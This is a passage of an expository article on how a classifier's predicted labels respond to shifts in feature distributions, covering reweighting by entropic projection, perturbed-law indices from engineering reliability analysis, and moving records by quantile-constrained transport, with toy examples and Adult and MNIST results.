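# Robustness of a classifier's predicted labels to changes in the distribution of one feature or a group of features

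## What is measured when a feature's distribution changes

A classifier is a program that assigns each record one label from a fixed set. A record might be a loan applicant, and its features are the input variables, such as age, income and years in the current job. Developers fit a classifier to past records and then apply it to new ones, which rarely have exactly the same distribution of features. For example, applicants may get older, incomes may fall in a recession, or a hospital may buy a scanner that reads slightly high. The tests described here measure how much a classifier's predicted labels would change if the distribution of one feature, or a group of features, changed. The analyst simulates this change in existing data.

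The test has four steps:

1. Fix the model. Training is over, and nothing in the test alters the classifier.
2. Alter the distribution of one feature, or of several together, by a stated amount.
3. Run the classifier on the altered data.
4. Compare the labels with those it gave on the original data, the baseline.

For example, suppose a dataset has five records with a single feature, whose values are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A classifier gives label 1 to values of 4 or more and label 0 to the rest, so the baseline share of label 1 is 0.40. The table shows two ways of shifting the feature's distribution upward. The first keeps every record's value but gives more weight to records with high values, and the second adds 1 to every value without changing the weights.

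| Original value | Original label | Original weight | New weight | Value plus 1 | New label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 6 | 1 |

Both alterations raise the share of label 1 from 0.40 to 0.60, but they are quite different operations. Describing the difference requires some terminology.

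### Distributions and the distance between them

A distribution is a list of possible values with the probability of each. In the toy data, each value from 1 to 5 has probability 0.2. Real records have many features, and the joint distribution gives the probability of every combination of their values. The marginal distribution of one feature gives the probability of each of its values, regardless of the other features. For example, the marginal distribution of age describes the ages of all applicants, whatever their incomes.

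Marginal distributions don't describe how features depend on each other. If the five records have a second feature with values 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, in the same order as the first, the two features rise together. Reversing the second feature's values, so that the record with value 1 has 50 and the record with value 5 has 10, makes one feature fall as the other rises but leaves both marginal distributions unchanged. The copula is the part of the joint distribution that differs between these two datasets. For data like these, it amounts to how the features' ranks are matched. Multiplying the second feature by ten changes its marginal distribution but not the copula, because every record keeps its rank. In *Quantile-constrained Wasserstein projections for robust interpretability of numerical and machine learning models*, Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2022) base their tests on this separation,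 stretching or squeezing marginal distributions while preserving the dependence between features.

After a classifier is deployed, more can change than the distribution of its features. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines a distribution shift as any difference between the training and test joint distributions of features and true labels. Covariate shift is the special case in which the distribution of the features changes but the relation between features and true label does not. It occurs, for example, if a lender's applicants become younger but a 25-year-old with a given income is as likely to repay as before. If a recession makes the same 25-year-old less likely to repay, the relation has changed, and altering the distribution of age will not reproduce that change.

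The test also needs a way to state how big an alteration is. Two measures dominate the literature. The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares probabilities value by value. For an original distribution $P$ with probabilities $p(x)$ and an altered one $Q$ with probabilities $q(x)$, it is

$$KL(Q,P)=\sum_x q(x)\,\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

For the new weights in the table, this comes to about 0.105, using natural logarithms. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives a different number, here 0.115, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. It is also infinite whenever $Q$ gives any probability to a value that has none under $P$. This happens when 1 is added to every record, because no original record had the value 6.

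The Wasserstein distance treats a distribution as a pile of sand and measures the least average cost of carting it into the shape of the other. Bachoc, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Entropic Variable Projection for Model Explainability and Interpretability*, give the standard definition,

$$W_1(P,Q)=\inf\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert U-V\rVert,$$

where $U$ follows $P$, $V$ follows $Q$, and the infimum runs over all ways of pairing them. Adding 1 to every record costs 1 per record, so the distance is 1. The reweighted data lie at a distance of 0.6. Both figures are in the feature's own units, which makes them easy to read and awkward to compare across features: the same shift in age is twelve times larger in months than in years. The Kullback-Leibler divergence has no such dependence on units, but it also takes no account of whether probability has moved to a neighbouring value or a remote one.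 Wasserstein limits are still a live subject, as *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* (2026) shows.

### Three measures of the effect

Let $f$ be the classifier, $x_i$ the $i$-th of $n$ records, and $x_i'$ the same record after the alteration. Record $i$ has true label $y_i$ and weight $w_i$, and the weights sum to 1. $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise.

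The predicted-label share is the proportion of the data that gets label $j$:

$$S_j=\sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{1}\{f(x_i')=j\}.$$

The label-change rate is the proportion of records whose own label differs before and after:

$$C=\frac1n\sum_i \mathbf{1}\{f(x_i)\neq f(x_i')\}.$$

And the error rate is the proportion that the classifier gets wrong:

$$E=\sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{1}\{f(x_i')\neq y_i\}.$$

Bachoc and colleagues change the weights of records but keep their values, and plot the share of records given a particular label and the error rate against the size of the change. The plots can show patterns that a single importance score would hide. For example, on a dataset where classifiers predict whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year, the share of predicted high earners rises with average age up to a point and then stops rising, for all three classifiers they trained.

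A change in the share of records predicted as label 1 is not in itself a fault. Suppose the true labels of the five toy records are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, so that the classifier errs only on the record with value 3 and its baseline error rate is 0.20. Under the new weights, the predicted share of label 1 rises to 0.60 and the error rate stays at 0.20. The true share also rises, from 0.60 to 0.80, so a classifier whose predicted share stayed the same would have been worse. Suppose instead that every value rises by 1 and the true labels stay the same. The predicted share again rises to 0.60, but the error rate falls to zero. That last result assumes that a record keeps its true label when its value changes, which nobody can check from the data. For example, no one observed whether an applicant would have repaid with a 10% higher income. An analyst who changes records' values must either make some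 such assumption or do without the error rate.

The change in a label's share can also differ from the label-change rate, because switches in opposite directions cancel in the share. In a problem with two labels and $n$ equally weighted records, let $g$ be the number of records that switch from 0 to 1 and $l$ the number that switch from 1 to 0. The share of label 1 changes by $(g-l)/n$, while the label-change rate is $(g+l)/n$. The label-change rate is therefore at least as large as the size of the change in the share, and it can be much larger.

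The toy classifier cannot show labels changing while the share of label 1 stays the same, because raising every value can only move records across its threshold in one direction. A classifier that gives label 1 only to the values 2 and 3, as a medical test might flag a "normal" reading, can show it. Adding 1 to every record moves the record that had value 1 into this range and the record that had value 3 out of it. The share of label 1 stays at 0.40, but two of the five labels change.

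Many individual labels can change even when the overall rate of positive labels changes little. In *FlipTest*, Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019) examined a hiring classifier trained on synthetic data about work experience and hair length, using a training method meant to equalise hiring rates between men and women. It hired 30% of 10,000 women and 27% of 10,000 men. They then matched each woman to a similar man using an approximate form of optimal transport, which turns one distribution into another with the least total change. The classifier hired 1,215 women whose male counterparts it rejected, and rejected 715 women whose counterparts it hired. Labels therefore differed in 1,930 pairs, or for 19% of the women, although the hiring rates differed by only three percentage points. The favoured women tended to have long hair and less experience, while the disfavoured women tended to have short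 hair and more experience.

Some of those changes are noise from the matching. With an exact match, the net number of changes would equal the gap in hiring, about 300, but here it is 500. But when Black and colleagues matched a distribution to itself, where an ideal match would change nothing, only about 3% of labels changed in each direction, even with a classifier they had deliberately made erratic, compared with 12% and 7% in the hiring example. They also prove that under exact matching of two equally large groups, the changes in the two directions are equal in number if and only if the two groups have equal predicted-label shares. Equal shares therefore don't limit the total number of changes.

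The same arithmetic applies when the records stay fixed and the model changes. Research on model updates calls the proportion of records that get a new label predictive churn. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of replacing a classifier that is 90% accurate with one that is 91% accurate. The replacement changes 1% of labels if the new classifier only corrects some of the old one's errors, and 19% if the two err on entirely different records. The 19% is the sum of the two error rates, 10% and 9%. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that churn cannot exceed this sum, because two correct predictions for the same record cannot disagree. This limit also applies when a feature is altered, but only if each record keeps its true label.

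The label-change rate depends on how records before the shift are paired with records after it, and the two distributions alone do not determine that pairing. If the toy records at 3 and 4 swap values, the original classifier changes two labels out of five, although the feature's distribution stays the same. Conversely, reweighting shifts the distribution without changing any record's value, so the label-change rate is zero however large the shift. A label-change rate is therefore close to meaningless without a description of how the analyst paired the records.

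### The engineer's version of the question

Engineers ran tests of this form on computer simulations before anyone applied them to classifiers. Such a simulation takes inputs whose exact values nobody knows, such as the flow of a river in its worst week of the year, and returns an output, such as the height of the water. The engineer describes each input by a probability distribution and studies a summary of the output, called the quantity of interest. This may be an average, a high quantile or the probability of an accident.

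Sensitivity analysis is the study of how the inputs influence that output. Iooss and Lemaître (2014), in *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods*, describe it as apportioning the uncertainty in the output to the different sources of uncertainty in the input. Early methods were local: they took derivatives at one point, which gives the effect of a small nudge and nothing about the rest of the range. Since the late 1980s global methods have varied the inputs over their whole range, and the best known of these yield the Sobol indices. For an output $Y$ and independent inputs $X_1,\dots,X_d$, the first-order index of input $i$ is

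$$S_i^{\text{Sobol}}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)},$$

the fraction of the output's variance that $X_i$ accounts for by itself. The total index adds every interaction in which $X_i$ takes part. The two can differ completely. If $Y$ is the product of two inputs, each equally likely to be $-1$ or $1$, then knowing one input alone gives no help in guessing $Y$. Both first-order indices are 0 and both total indices are 1.

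All of this takes the input distributions as given. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty*, point out that these distributions are typically unknown and that analysts choose them from limited data or judgement, so the indices may not hold under a modest change in the assumptions. What happens if the assumed distribution is wrong is a separate question, and it is the one that matters for classifiers applied to new data. Gauchy, Stenger and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Geometry Approach to Robustness Analysis for the Uncertainty Quantification*, call the study of this question robustness analysis and treat it as a recent branch of sensitivity analysis. They apply it to a simulated loss of coolant in a nuclear reactor, where several dozen physical parameters are imprecisely known and the results must convince a regulator.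 *Fisher-Rao distance between truncated distributions and robustness analysis in uncertainty quantification* (2024) describes such analyses as an important part of uncertainty studies in general.

Lemaître, Sergienko and colleagues (2012), in *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis*, had drawn the distinction from conversations with practitioners. Some engineers want to rank the inputs and treat their distributions as perfectly known. Others doubt the shape they assumed for a distribution, or the parameters they estimated for it, and want to know how an error there would affect the result. One of the paper's test cases shows how much the answers to these two questions can differ. A system has four independent inputs, each following a standard normal distribution, and it fails when $X_1-6X_2+4X_3$ exceeds 16, so the fourth input has no effect. The failure probability is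 about 0.014. For $X_2$, the first-order Sobol index, computed on whether the system fails, is 0.26 and the total index is 0.94, so $X_2$ is clearly the most influential input. If the mean of $X_2$ is actually $-1$ instead of 0, the formula for this system gives a failure probability of about 0.085, six times the original. With a mean of $+1$, the probability drops to about 0.0013. The Sobol index is a single positive number and doesn't show the direction or size of these changes.

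*Reliability sensitivity analysis based on probability distribution perturbation* (2013) sets out the remedy in its barest form: alter the distribution of one input, keep the others as they are, and compute the failure probability again. This is the four-step test, and the resemblance is exact. In the notation of Lemaître and colleagues, a system fails when a function $G$ of its inputs is negative, and the failure probability is

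$$P_{\text{fail}}=\int \mathbf{1}\{G(x)<0\}\,p(x)\,dx,$$

where $p$ is the joint density of the inputs. Define a classifier that assigns the label "fail" when $G(x)<0$ and "safe" otherwise. The failure probability is then the predicted-label share of "fail", taken over a distribution instead of a finite dataset. The engineer estimates it by drawing many random inputs and counting failures, at which point the dataset is finite too. In their model of a river flooding an industrial site, 100,000 simulated records gave a probability of 0.00086, which is 86 records labelled "fail".

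Any method for recomputing a failure probability under a changed input distribution will therefore also recompute a predicted-label share, and Bachoc and colleagues say they took their method from failure-probability analysis. But the two settings differ in some ways. Engineers usually specify the input distribution, while users of a classifier have only the records, as Il Idrissi and colleagues note. Engineers also commonly assume that inputs are independent, which is seldom reasonable for age and income. A simulation run has no true label to compare with, so failure-probability analysis has no counterpart to a classifier's error rate.

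In *Bridging the Gap Between Machine Learning and Sensitivity Analysis*, Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023) argue that interpreting machine-learning models is, in general, a form of sensitivity analysis. They treat training, tuning and explaining a model as a chain of functions, in which each interpretation method measures how some output responds to some input. As evidence, they list ideas that machine-learning researchers developed a second time. The decomposition behind Sobol indices dates back to Wassily Hoeffding's work in 1948, and one of its ingredients reappeared in machine learning in 2001 as the partial dependence plot, a graph of the average prediction against one feature. Analysts of simulations have grouped inputs for decades, whereas machine-learning researchers began grouping features only recently.

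The historical case is persuasive, but it is less clear that the methods work equally well for classifiers. Scholbeck and colleagues raise the main difficulty. An engineer can often query a physical simulation anywhere in its input space and get a meaningful answer. A classifier, however, learns from features that depend on one another, so it sees little or no data in large regions of the input space, and its labels there need not reflect anything real. One may reply that those labels are still what the classifier would output, which is all a diagnosis of the classifier requires. Scholbeck and colleagues grant that this reply has some force, but question the value of explaining a model that no longer reflects the world. They also warn that a feature's effect on the prediction is no evidence of an effect on the actual outcome. The first problem is the most serious for robustness tests, because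 step two of the test can easily create records that would never occur in practice.

Studies differ in how they carry out step two. One approach keeps every record as observed but gives some records more weight, as the perturbed-law indices in reactor and flood studies do. Another gives records new feature values until the feature has the distribution the analyst wants. A third specifies the damage in advance and searches for the smallest shift that causes it. In work on adversarial robustness, an attacker perturbs each record separately, within a fixed bound, to try to change its label.

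## Reweighting the observed records

A lender can estimate how its classifier would treat an older population by reweighting the applicants already in its records. It leaves each applicant's age unchanged but counts older applicants more heavily and younger ones less, until the weighted average age reaches the value of interest. It then uses these weights to recompute the share of applicants the classifier accepts. Ethik AI's *How It Works*, a tutorial for software that does this, compares the method to raising a die's average roll by loading it to make a 6 more likely, instead of replacing the 6 with a 7.

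The main argument for reweighting is that every record in the altered data is real. If the lender instead subtracted ten years from every age, some 28-year-olds with doctorates would become 18-year-olds with doctorates. Bachoc, Gamboa and colleagues reject artificial records for this reason in *Explaining machine learning models using entropic variable projection* (2023), the final version of their 2018 paper on classifiers. They point out that new records may be outliers, and that changing one feature at a time usually ignores its correlation with the others.

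Reweighting also takes little computation, because the classifier has already labelled every record and the analyst needs no new predictions. An auditor with only a table of past applicants and the decisions on them could run the test without access to the classifier.

Reweighting keeps each record's true label, so the analyst can recompute the error rate as well as the share of records given each predicted label. Weights that depend only on the features simulate covariate shift, so the new error rate is valid only if the real change is also a covariate shift.

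### Perturbed-law indices

In their studies of failure probabilities, Lemaître and colleagues assume independent inputs and replace the density $p_i$ of one of them with a perturbed density $p_{i\delta}$, where $\delta$ specifies the change, such as a new mean. They then compare the new failure probability, $P_{i\delta}$, with the original one, $P_{\text{fail}}$, using the index

$$I_{i\delta}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{P_{i\delta}}{P_{\text{fail}}}-1 & \text{if } P_{i\delta}\ge P_{\text{fail}},\\[2ex] 1-\dfrac{P_{\text{fail}}}{P_{i\delta}} & \text{if } P_{i\delta}<P_{\text{fail}}.\end{cases}$$

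Later work calls this the perturbed-law index ("law" here means a probability distribution). An index of 0 means that the perturbation did not change the probability of failure. A positive index means that failure became more likely, so the original estimate may understate the risk if the assumed distribution is wrong, and the engineer has reason to study that input more closely. A negative index means that failure became less likely, so the original estimate was conservative with respect to this change.

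The two-part formula treats increases and decreases alike. An index of 3 means the failure probability is four times the original, and an index of −3 means it is a quarter of the original. In the four-input system described earlier, moving the mean of $X_2$ from 0 to −1 multiplies the failure probability by about 6, an index of about 5.1. Moving the mean to +1 divides the probability by about 11, an index of about −10.1. The ordinary relative change for the second shift would be −0.91. Relative change cannot fall below −1, so a large drop would look much less important than a rise by the same factor.

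Computing $P_{i\delta}$ seems to require running the simulation again with the perturbed input, which can be very slow. In the carbon-storage problem that *Reliability sensitivity analysis based on probability distribution perturbation* studies, a single run of the reservoir model takes between a few minutes and several days. But the original runs are enough. The perturbed failure probability is

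$$P_{i\delta}=\int \mathbf{1}\{G(x)<0\}\,\frac{p_{i\delta}(x_i)}{p_i(x_i)}\,p(x)\,dx .$$

The fraction is a likelihood ratio. It gives how many times more probable the value $x_i$ is under the perturbed distribution than under the original one. With $N$ original runs $x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(N)}$, the engineer can therefore estimate the new probability by

$$\hat P_{i\delta}=\frac1N\sum_{m=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{G(x^{(m)})<0\}\,\frac{p_{i\delta}(x_i^{(m)})}{p_i(x_i^{(m)})},$$

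so that each failed run counts as its likelihood ratio instead of as 1. For example, suppose an input follows a standard normal distribution and the engineer wants to know what would happen if its mean were −1. The ratio at a value $x$ is $\exp(-x-\tfrac12)$. A failure at $x=-2$ then counts as about 4.5 failures, and one at $x=1$ as about 0.22. The same runs serve for every input and every size of shift. Lemaître and colleagues call this "reverse" importance sampling. In ordinary importance sampling, the analyst draws from a convenient distribution in order to learn about a distribution chosen beforehand, whereas here the draws come first.

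Lemaître and colleagues used a single set of runs of their flood model to estimate the effect of 40 shifts in the mean of each of four inputs. The shifts ranged from one standard deviation below the original mean to one above it. Raising the average river flow made flooding much more likely. Raising the average Strickler coefficient, which is higher when water passes more easily over the riverbed, made it much less likely. The two inputs describing riverbed height had small effects with overlapping confidence intervals, so it was unclear from these runs which mattered more.

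Another test used a standard function with three inputs, adapted so that 614 of 100,000 runs failed. The total Sobol indices were 0.82, 0.68 and 0.93, so all three inputs matter and ranking them gives an engineer little guidance. The perturbed-law indices gave more detail, showing that a large increase in the mean of the first input practically eliminates failures, which all occur at negative values of that input. Moving the mean of the third input close to either end of its range makes failure more than ten times as likely.

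In *Sensitivity Analysis Using Perturbed-Law Based Indices for Quantiles*, Sueur, Iooss and Delage (2017) base the index on a quantile of the output instead of the failure probability. To estimate the 95% quantile under a perturbed distribution, they sort the original outputs and add up their likelihood ratios, starting from the lowest output, until the sum reaches 95% of the total. They applied this to a model of a component in a power plant's hydraulic system that may face a sudden peak in temperature. Nine physical constants in the model were uncertain, and the only information about each was a range judged by experts. The engineers had assumed that every value within a range was equally likely, which is hard to defend, so the assumption was worth testing. With 1,000 runs, the largest effect that Sueur and colleagues report is a 4% increase in the 95% quantile of the peak temperature.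 For a classifier that outputs a score before it assigns a label, the same calculation would give a quantile of the scores.

### Choosing the weights

When an analyst has records instead of a known density, choosing a new mean does not determine the records' weights, because many sets of weights give the same mean. In the five toy records, values of 4 or more get label 1. An analyst could raise the mean from 3 to 4 by putting all the weight on the record with value 4, and the share of label 1 would be 1. Splitting the weight equally between the records with values 3 and 5 also gives a mean of 4, but a share of 0.5.

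Bachoc and colleagues choose the weights that depart least from equal weights, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Lemaître and colleagues used the same rule to choose their perturbed densities. The name for this operation is entropic projection. Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the values of the feature in $n$ records and $t$ the new mean. The problem is to minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\log(n w_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i w_i=1,\quad \sum_i w_i x_i=t .$$

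The standard method is to attach a multiplier to each constraint, here $\mu$ for the sum of the weights and $\xi$ for the mean, and to set the derivative with respect to each $w_i$ to zero. This gives

$$\log(n w_i)+1-\mu-\xi x_i=0 .$$

The logarithm of a record's weight is therefore a straight line in its feature value. Since the weights must sum to 1,

$$w_i=\frac{e^{\xi x_i}}{\sum_{k} e^{\xi x_k}} .$$

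A positive $\xi$ gives more weight to records with higher values and so raises the mean, while a negative $\xi$ lowers it. The weights are likelihood ratios divided by $n$, so the method is the engineers' calculation with the observed data in place of a known density. Unlike the engineers, Bachoc and colleagues do not assume that the features are independent. Each weight applies to a whole record, so the result includes the effects of correlated features.

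It remains to find the $\xi$ that produces the required mean. Bachoc and colleagues obtain it by minimising

$$H(\xi)=\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_i e^{\xi x_i}\Big)-\xi t .$$

The first derivative of $H$ is the weighted mean minus $t$, so it is zero exactly when the weighted mean equals $t$. The second derivative is the weighted variance, which is positive unless all the values are equal. $H$ is therefore strictly convex and has at most one minimum, which simple numerical methods find quickly. Bachoc and colleagues build on results that Imre Csiszár published in 1975 and 1984 to prove that the solution exists and is unique whenever $t$ lies strictly between the smallest and largest observed values.

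For the five records and a target mean of 4, Newton's method starts at $\xi=0$, where the weights are equal, the mean is 3 and the variance is 2. The first step divides the difference between the target and the mean, which is 1, by the variance. This gives $\xi=0.5$ and a mean of about 3.91. The next two steps give 0.564 and 0.566, and at 0.566 the mean is 4. Each record then has about 1.76 times the weight of the record one unit below it.

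| Value | Predicted label | Weight at mean 3 | Weight at mean 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.048 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.084 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.148 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.261 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.459 |

The share of label 1 rises from 0.40 to about 0.72, although no record's label changes. This rise corresponds to a perturbed-law index of 0.8. The new weights have a Kullback-Leibler divergence of about 0.265 from the original ones, the smallest possible for weights that give the feature a mean of 4. If the true labels are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, as before, the error rate falls from 0.20 to about 0.15, because the only record the classifier gets wrong, the one with value 3, loses weight.

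Adding 1 to every value also gave a mean of 4 but raised the share only to 0.60. The choice of method can also matter in real data. *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* uses census data on adult incomes to compare entropic projection with a method that moves records to new values. Under both methods, the number of predicted high earners rises with average weekly working hours, but it rises more under entropic projection. It also rises with age under both methods, but moving the records produces a peak around middle age, which the paper describes as more realistic. A statement such as "raising the mean by one unit changes the share by 0.32" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how the mean was raised.

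### Several means, variances and covariances

The same derivation works for the average of any function of a record. The analyst chooses one or more functions $\Phi_1,\dots,\Phi_k$ and a target average for each, and the weights become

$$w_i\propto\exp\big(\xi_1\Phi_1(i)+\dots+\xi_k\Phi_k(i)\big),$$

with one multiplier per target. Bachoc and colleagues work out the cases that are most useful in practice:

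- To set the means of several features at once, the functions are the features themselves.
- To set the variance of a feature to $v$ while keeping its mean $m$, the functions are $x$ and $x^2$, with targets $m$ and $m^2+v$.
- To set the covariance of two features to $c$ while keeping their means $m_1$ and $m_2$, the functions are $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1x_2$, with targets $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_1m_2+c$.

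A change in variance can alter the predictions even if the mean stays the same, so an analyst who tests only changes in the mean can miss its effect. Suppose the analyst keeps the mean of the five records at 3 and raises the variance from 2 to 3. The weights on the values 1 and 5 rise to about 0.35 each, those on 2 and 4 fall to 0.11, and the weight on 3 falls to 0.08. The share of label 1 increases from 0.40 to 0.46.

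Several targets can also conflict. If the five records have a second feature with values 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 in the same order, any weights that raise the mean of the first feature to 4 also raise the mean of the second to 40, so no weights can give means of 4 and 20. In general, the targets must equal a weighted average of the observed records, with a positive weight on every record. Bachoc and colleagues had no trouble meeting this condition in their examples, but it becomes harder to meet as the number of targets grows, because the data may lack the records needed to produce an unusual combination.

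The functions may also involve the predicted or true label. An analyst could, for example, require a lower error rate and see which features' distributions change. Weights that depend on the true label alter the relation between the features and that label, so using them no longer tests covariate shift.

### Tests on incomes and images

Bachoc and colleagues' most detailed example uses the Adult income dataset mentioned earlier, which has about 32,000 records with 14 features each. They trained a logistic regression and two classifiers built from many decision trees, XGBoost and a random forest, on 25,600 of the records. They then reweighted the remaining 6,400 records to shift the mean of each of five numerical features in turn, at 21 levels of stress. Level 0 changes nothing, level 1 raises the mean to the feature's 95% quantile, and level −1 lowers it to the 5% quantile.

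Raising the mean level of education strongly increased the share of predicted high earners with all three classifiers. For XGBoost, Bachoc and colleagues also varied education and weekly working hours together, which showed an interaction that varying each separately could not have shown. At the highest levels of education, the share of predicted high earners fell slightly once average hours exceeded 52 a week, but with less than 12 years of education it did not.

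The error rates, in contrast, responded most to increases in education and working hours, and an increase in hours made the prediction task hardest. Bachoc and colleagues' explanation is that people with high incomes usually work long hours, but so do many people with lower incomes. A population with longer hours therefore contains more cases that are difficult to classify.

The Ethik AI tutorial gives figures for a similar classifier on the same dataset, with 8,141 test records. The average predicted probability of a high income rises from 0.16 at a mean age of 30 to 0.27 at a mean age of 45. It rises from 0.09 to 0.55 when the mean education level moves from 5 to 14 on the dataset's numerical scale. Accuracy falls as the mean age rises, from 91.4% at 30 to 86.6% at 45. It is 99.6% at a mean age of 19, but the average predicted probability there is below 1%, so a rule that labeled everyone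 a low earner would probably do about as well.

To check the method against a known answer, Bachoc and colleagues generated a million records with five independent features. They set the outcome by a formula with coefficients −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, and used these true outcomes in place of a classifier's predictions. Reweighting each feature in turn recovered the sign and order of the coefficients.

A second experiment with real data uses MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, and treats each pixel as a feature. Bachoc and colleagues trained a neural network on 60,000 of the images, and it classified more than 99% of the 10,000 test images correctly. For each pixel, they reweighted the test images to make that pixel bright on average, then dark, and recorded how the share of images assigned to each digit changed. The resulting maps seem easy to read. For example, they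 show that the most distinctive part of a 9 is the link between the loop and the stroke below it, and that pixels at the edge of the image have no effect.

Reweighting for all 784 pixels took about 9 seconds on a laptop. Bachoc and colleagues compare this with about 7 hours for LIME and 10 hours for SHAP, two popular methods for explaining individual predictions. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around one record, and SHAP divides a prediction among the features by a rule from game theory. The comparison is not quite fair, because both methods are meant to explain one record at a time, and the reported times are for averaging their output over every test image of a seven. Reweighting was also fast in separate timings with 21 levels of stress. It took 0.76 seconds for 10 features and 10,000 records, and about a minute and a half for 1,000 features or a million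 records.

A more serious problem with the MNIST maps is that they reveal little about which pixels the network uses. They show where people put ink when they write each digit. The network's labels match the true labels for more than 99% of the test images, so unless the new weights fall heavily on the errors, the share of images it labels as nines is almost the same as the share that are nines. One could therefore draw nearly the same maps from the true labels, without the network. The experiment with a million generated records also worked without a classifier.

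Reweighting is still useful as a test of robustness, because it directly estimates how many loans a lender's classifier would approve in an older population, or how many errors it would make there. Bachoc and colleagues also treat the curves as explanations of how a classifier works, which is harder to justify. An accurate classifier that ignores age could still produce a steep age curve if it relied on features that vary with age.

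### What reweighting leaves out

Reweighting cannot test feature values that are absent from the data. The target mean must lie between the smallest and largest observed values, and as it approaches either end, the weight concentrates on the records nearest that end. To give the five toy records a mean of 4.9, the analyst would have to put about 91% of the weight on the record with value 5. No weights can produce a mean of 6. The engineers' method has the same restriction. Lemaître and colleagues note that the perturbed density cannot cover a wider range than the original, because the original runs contain no information about what happens outside it. If a hospital's new scanner gives readings above any in its records, reweighting those records cannot show how the classifier will label the new readings.

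Bachoc and colleagues describe reweighted data as plausible because the records are real and the new distribution is as close as possible to the old one. However, the Ethik AI tutorial acknowledges that the smallest possible divergence may still be large. When reweighting lowers the mean age in the Adult data from about 38.5 to 25, 14% of the records carry half of the total weight, which also makes estimates less precise. The reweighted population may not resemble any real one, even though each person in it exists. Bachoc and colleagues say that their results will be less relevant to new data whose distribution differs completely from that of the test set.

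Reweighting doesn't change any record's predicted label, so the test can show that a classifier would approve more loans in an older population, but not whether a particular applicant would get a different decision at a different age. That requires changing the applicant's age and running the classifier again.

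## Moving records to new feature values

Transport changes the records' feature values and keeps their weights the same. If a hospital is about to buy a scanner that reads slightly high, an analyst can raise the readings in the hospital's existing records, run the classifier on the altered records and compare each patient's new label with the old one. Unlike reweighted data, the altered records can include readings higher than any in the original records.

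Il Idrissi and colleagues build their method on this advantage. They want a perturbation that experts in the field can understand, that works for any model and any distribution, that keeps the data close to the original, and that reaches feature values that are rare or absent in the data. Perturbations based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence fail the last condition. Il Idrissi and colleagues also object that such methods assume that the mean, or whatever other average the analyst sets, exists. This assumption restricts an engineer who specifies a distribution with very heavy tails, but not someone who has a dataset, since every finite set of numbers has a mean.

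Transport also gives clearer evidence than reweighting about the classifier itself. If the analyst changes only the ages, a classifier that ignores age gives every record the same label as before, so its age curve is flat, whereas reweighting could make it steep. Any label that changes shows that the classifier responds to age. However, the classifier has to relabel every altered dataset.

### Stating the shift in quantiles

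The $\alpha$-quantile of a feature is the value that a proportion $\alpha$ of the records do not exceed, so the median is the 0.5-quantile. Il Idrissi and colleagues use quantiles because people who work with risk already think in terms of them. In one of their examples, analysts expect an economic shock to lower a country's median monthly wage from 2,000 to 1,800 dollars. No data on the new wages exist yet, and economists want to know whether they can still trust a model they built on the old ones.

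The method has two standard perturbations. A quantile shift moves one quantile, whose present value is $p$, within a range that runs from $\eta_0$ below it to $\eta_1$ above it. An intensity $\theta$ between −1 and 1 sets the new value:

$$b(\theta)=\begin{cases}p+\theta\,(p-\eta_0) & \text{if } -1\le\theta<0,\\ p+\theta\,(\eta_1-p) & \text{if } 0\le\theta\le 1.\end{cases}$$

The other perturbation widens or narrows a feature's range while keeping its midpoint fixed. If the values run from $\omega_0$ to $\omega_1$ with midpoint $c$, the new limits are $c\pm\kappa(\omega_1-\omega_0)/2$. The analyst chooses $\eta$, and $\kappa$ varies between $1/\eta$ and $\eta$. Il Idrissi and colleagues apply this to a river model in which the Strickler coefficient of the riverbed lies between 20 and 50, although the riverbed's true condition is uncertain. With $\eta=2$, the range can shrink to between 27.5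 and 42.5 or grow to between 5 and 65. The widest range includes riverbeds overgrown with algae at the low end and much smoother ones at the high end.

### From quantiles to moved records

A few fixed quantiles leave most of the new distribution open, just as a new mean leaves the weights open. Il Idrissi and colleagues choose the distribution nearest to the original in the 2-Wasserstein distance, which charges for the square of the distance that each record moves. For a single feature this distance has a convenient form. Let $F_P(x)$ be the proportion of records with values up to $x$ in the original distribution $P$, and let $F_P^{-1}(u)$ be its $u$-quantile. For a new distribution $Q$,

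$$W_2^2(P,Q)=\int_0^1\big(F_P^{-1}(u)-F_Q^{-1}(u)\big)^2\,du .$$

The analyst therefore fits a non-decreasing curve that meets the chosen quantiles and is as close as possible to the original quantile curve.

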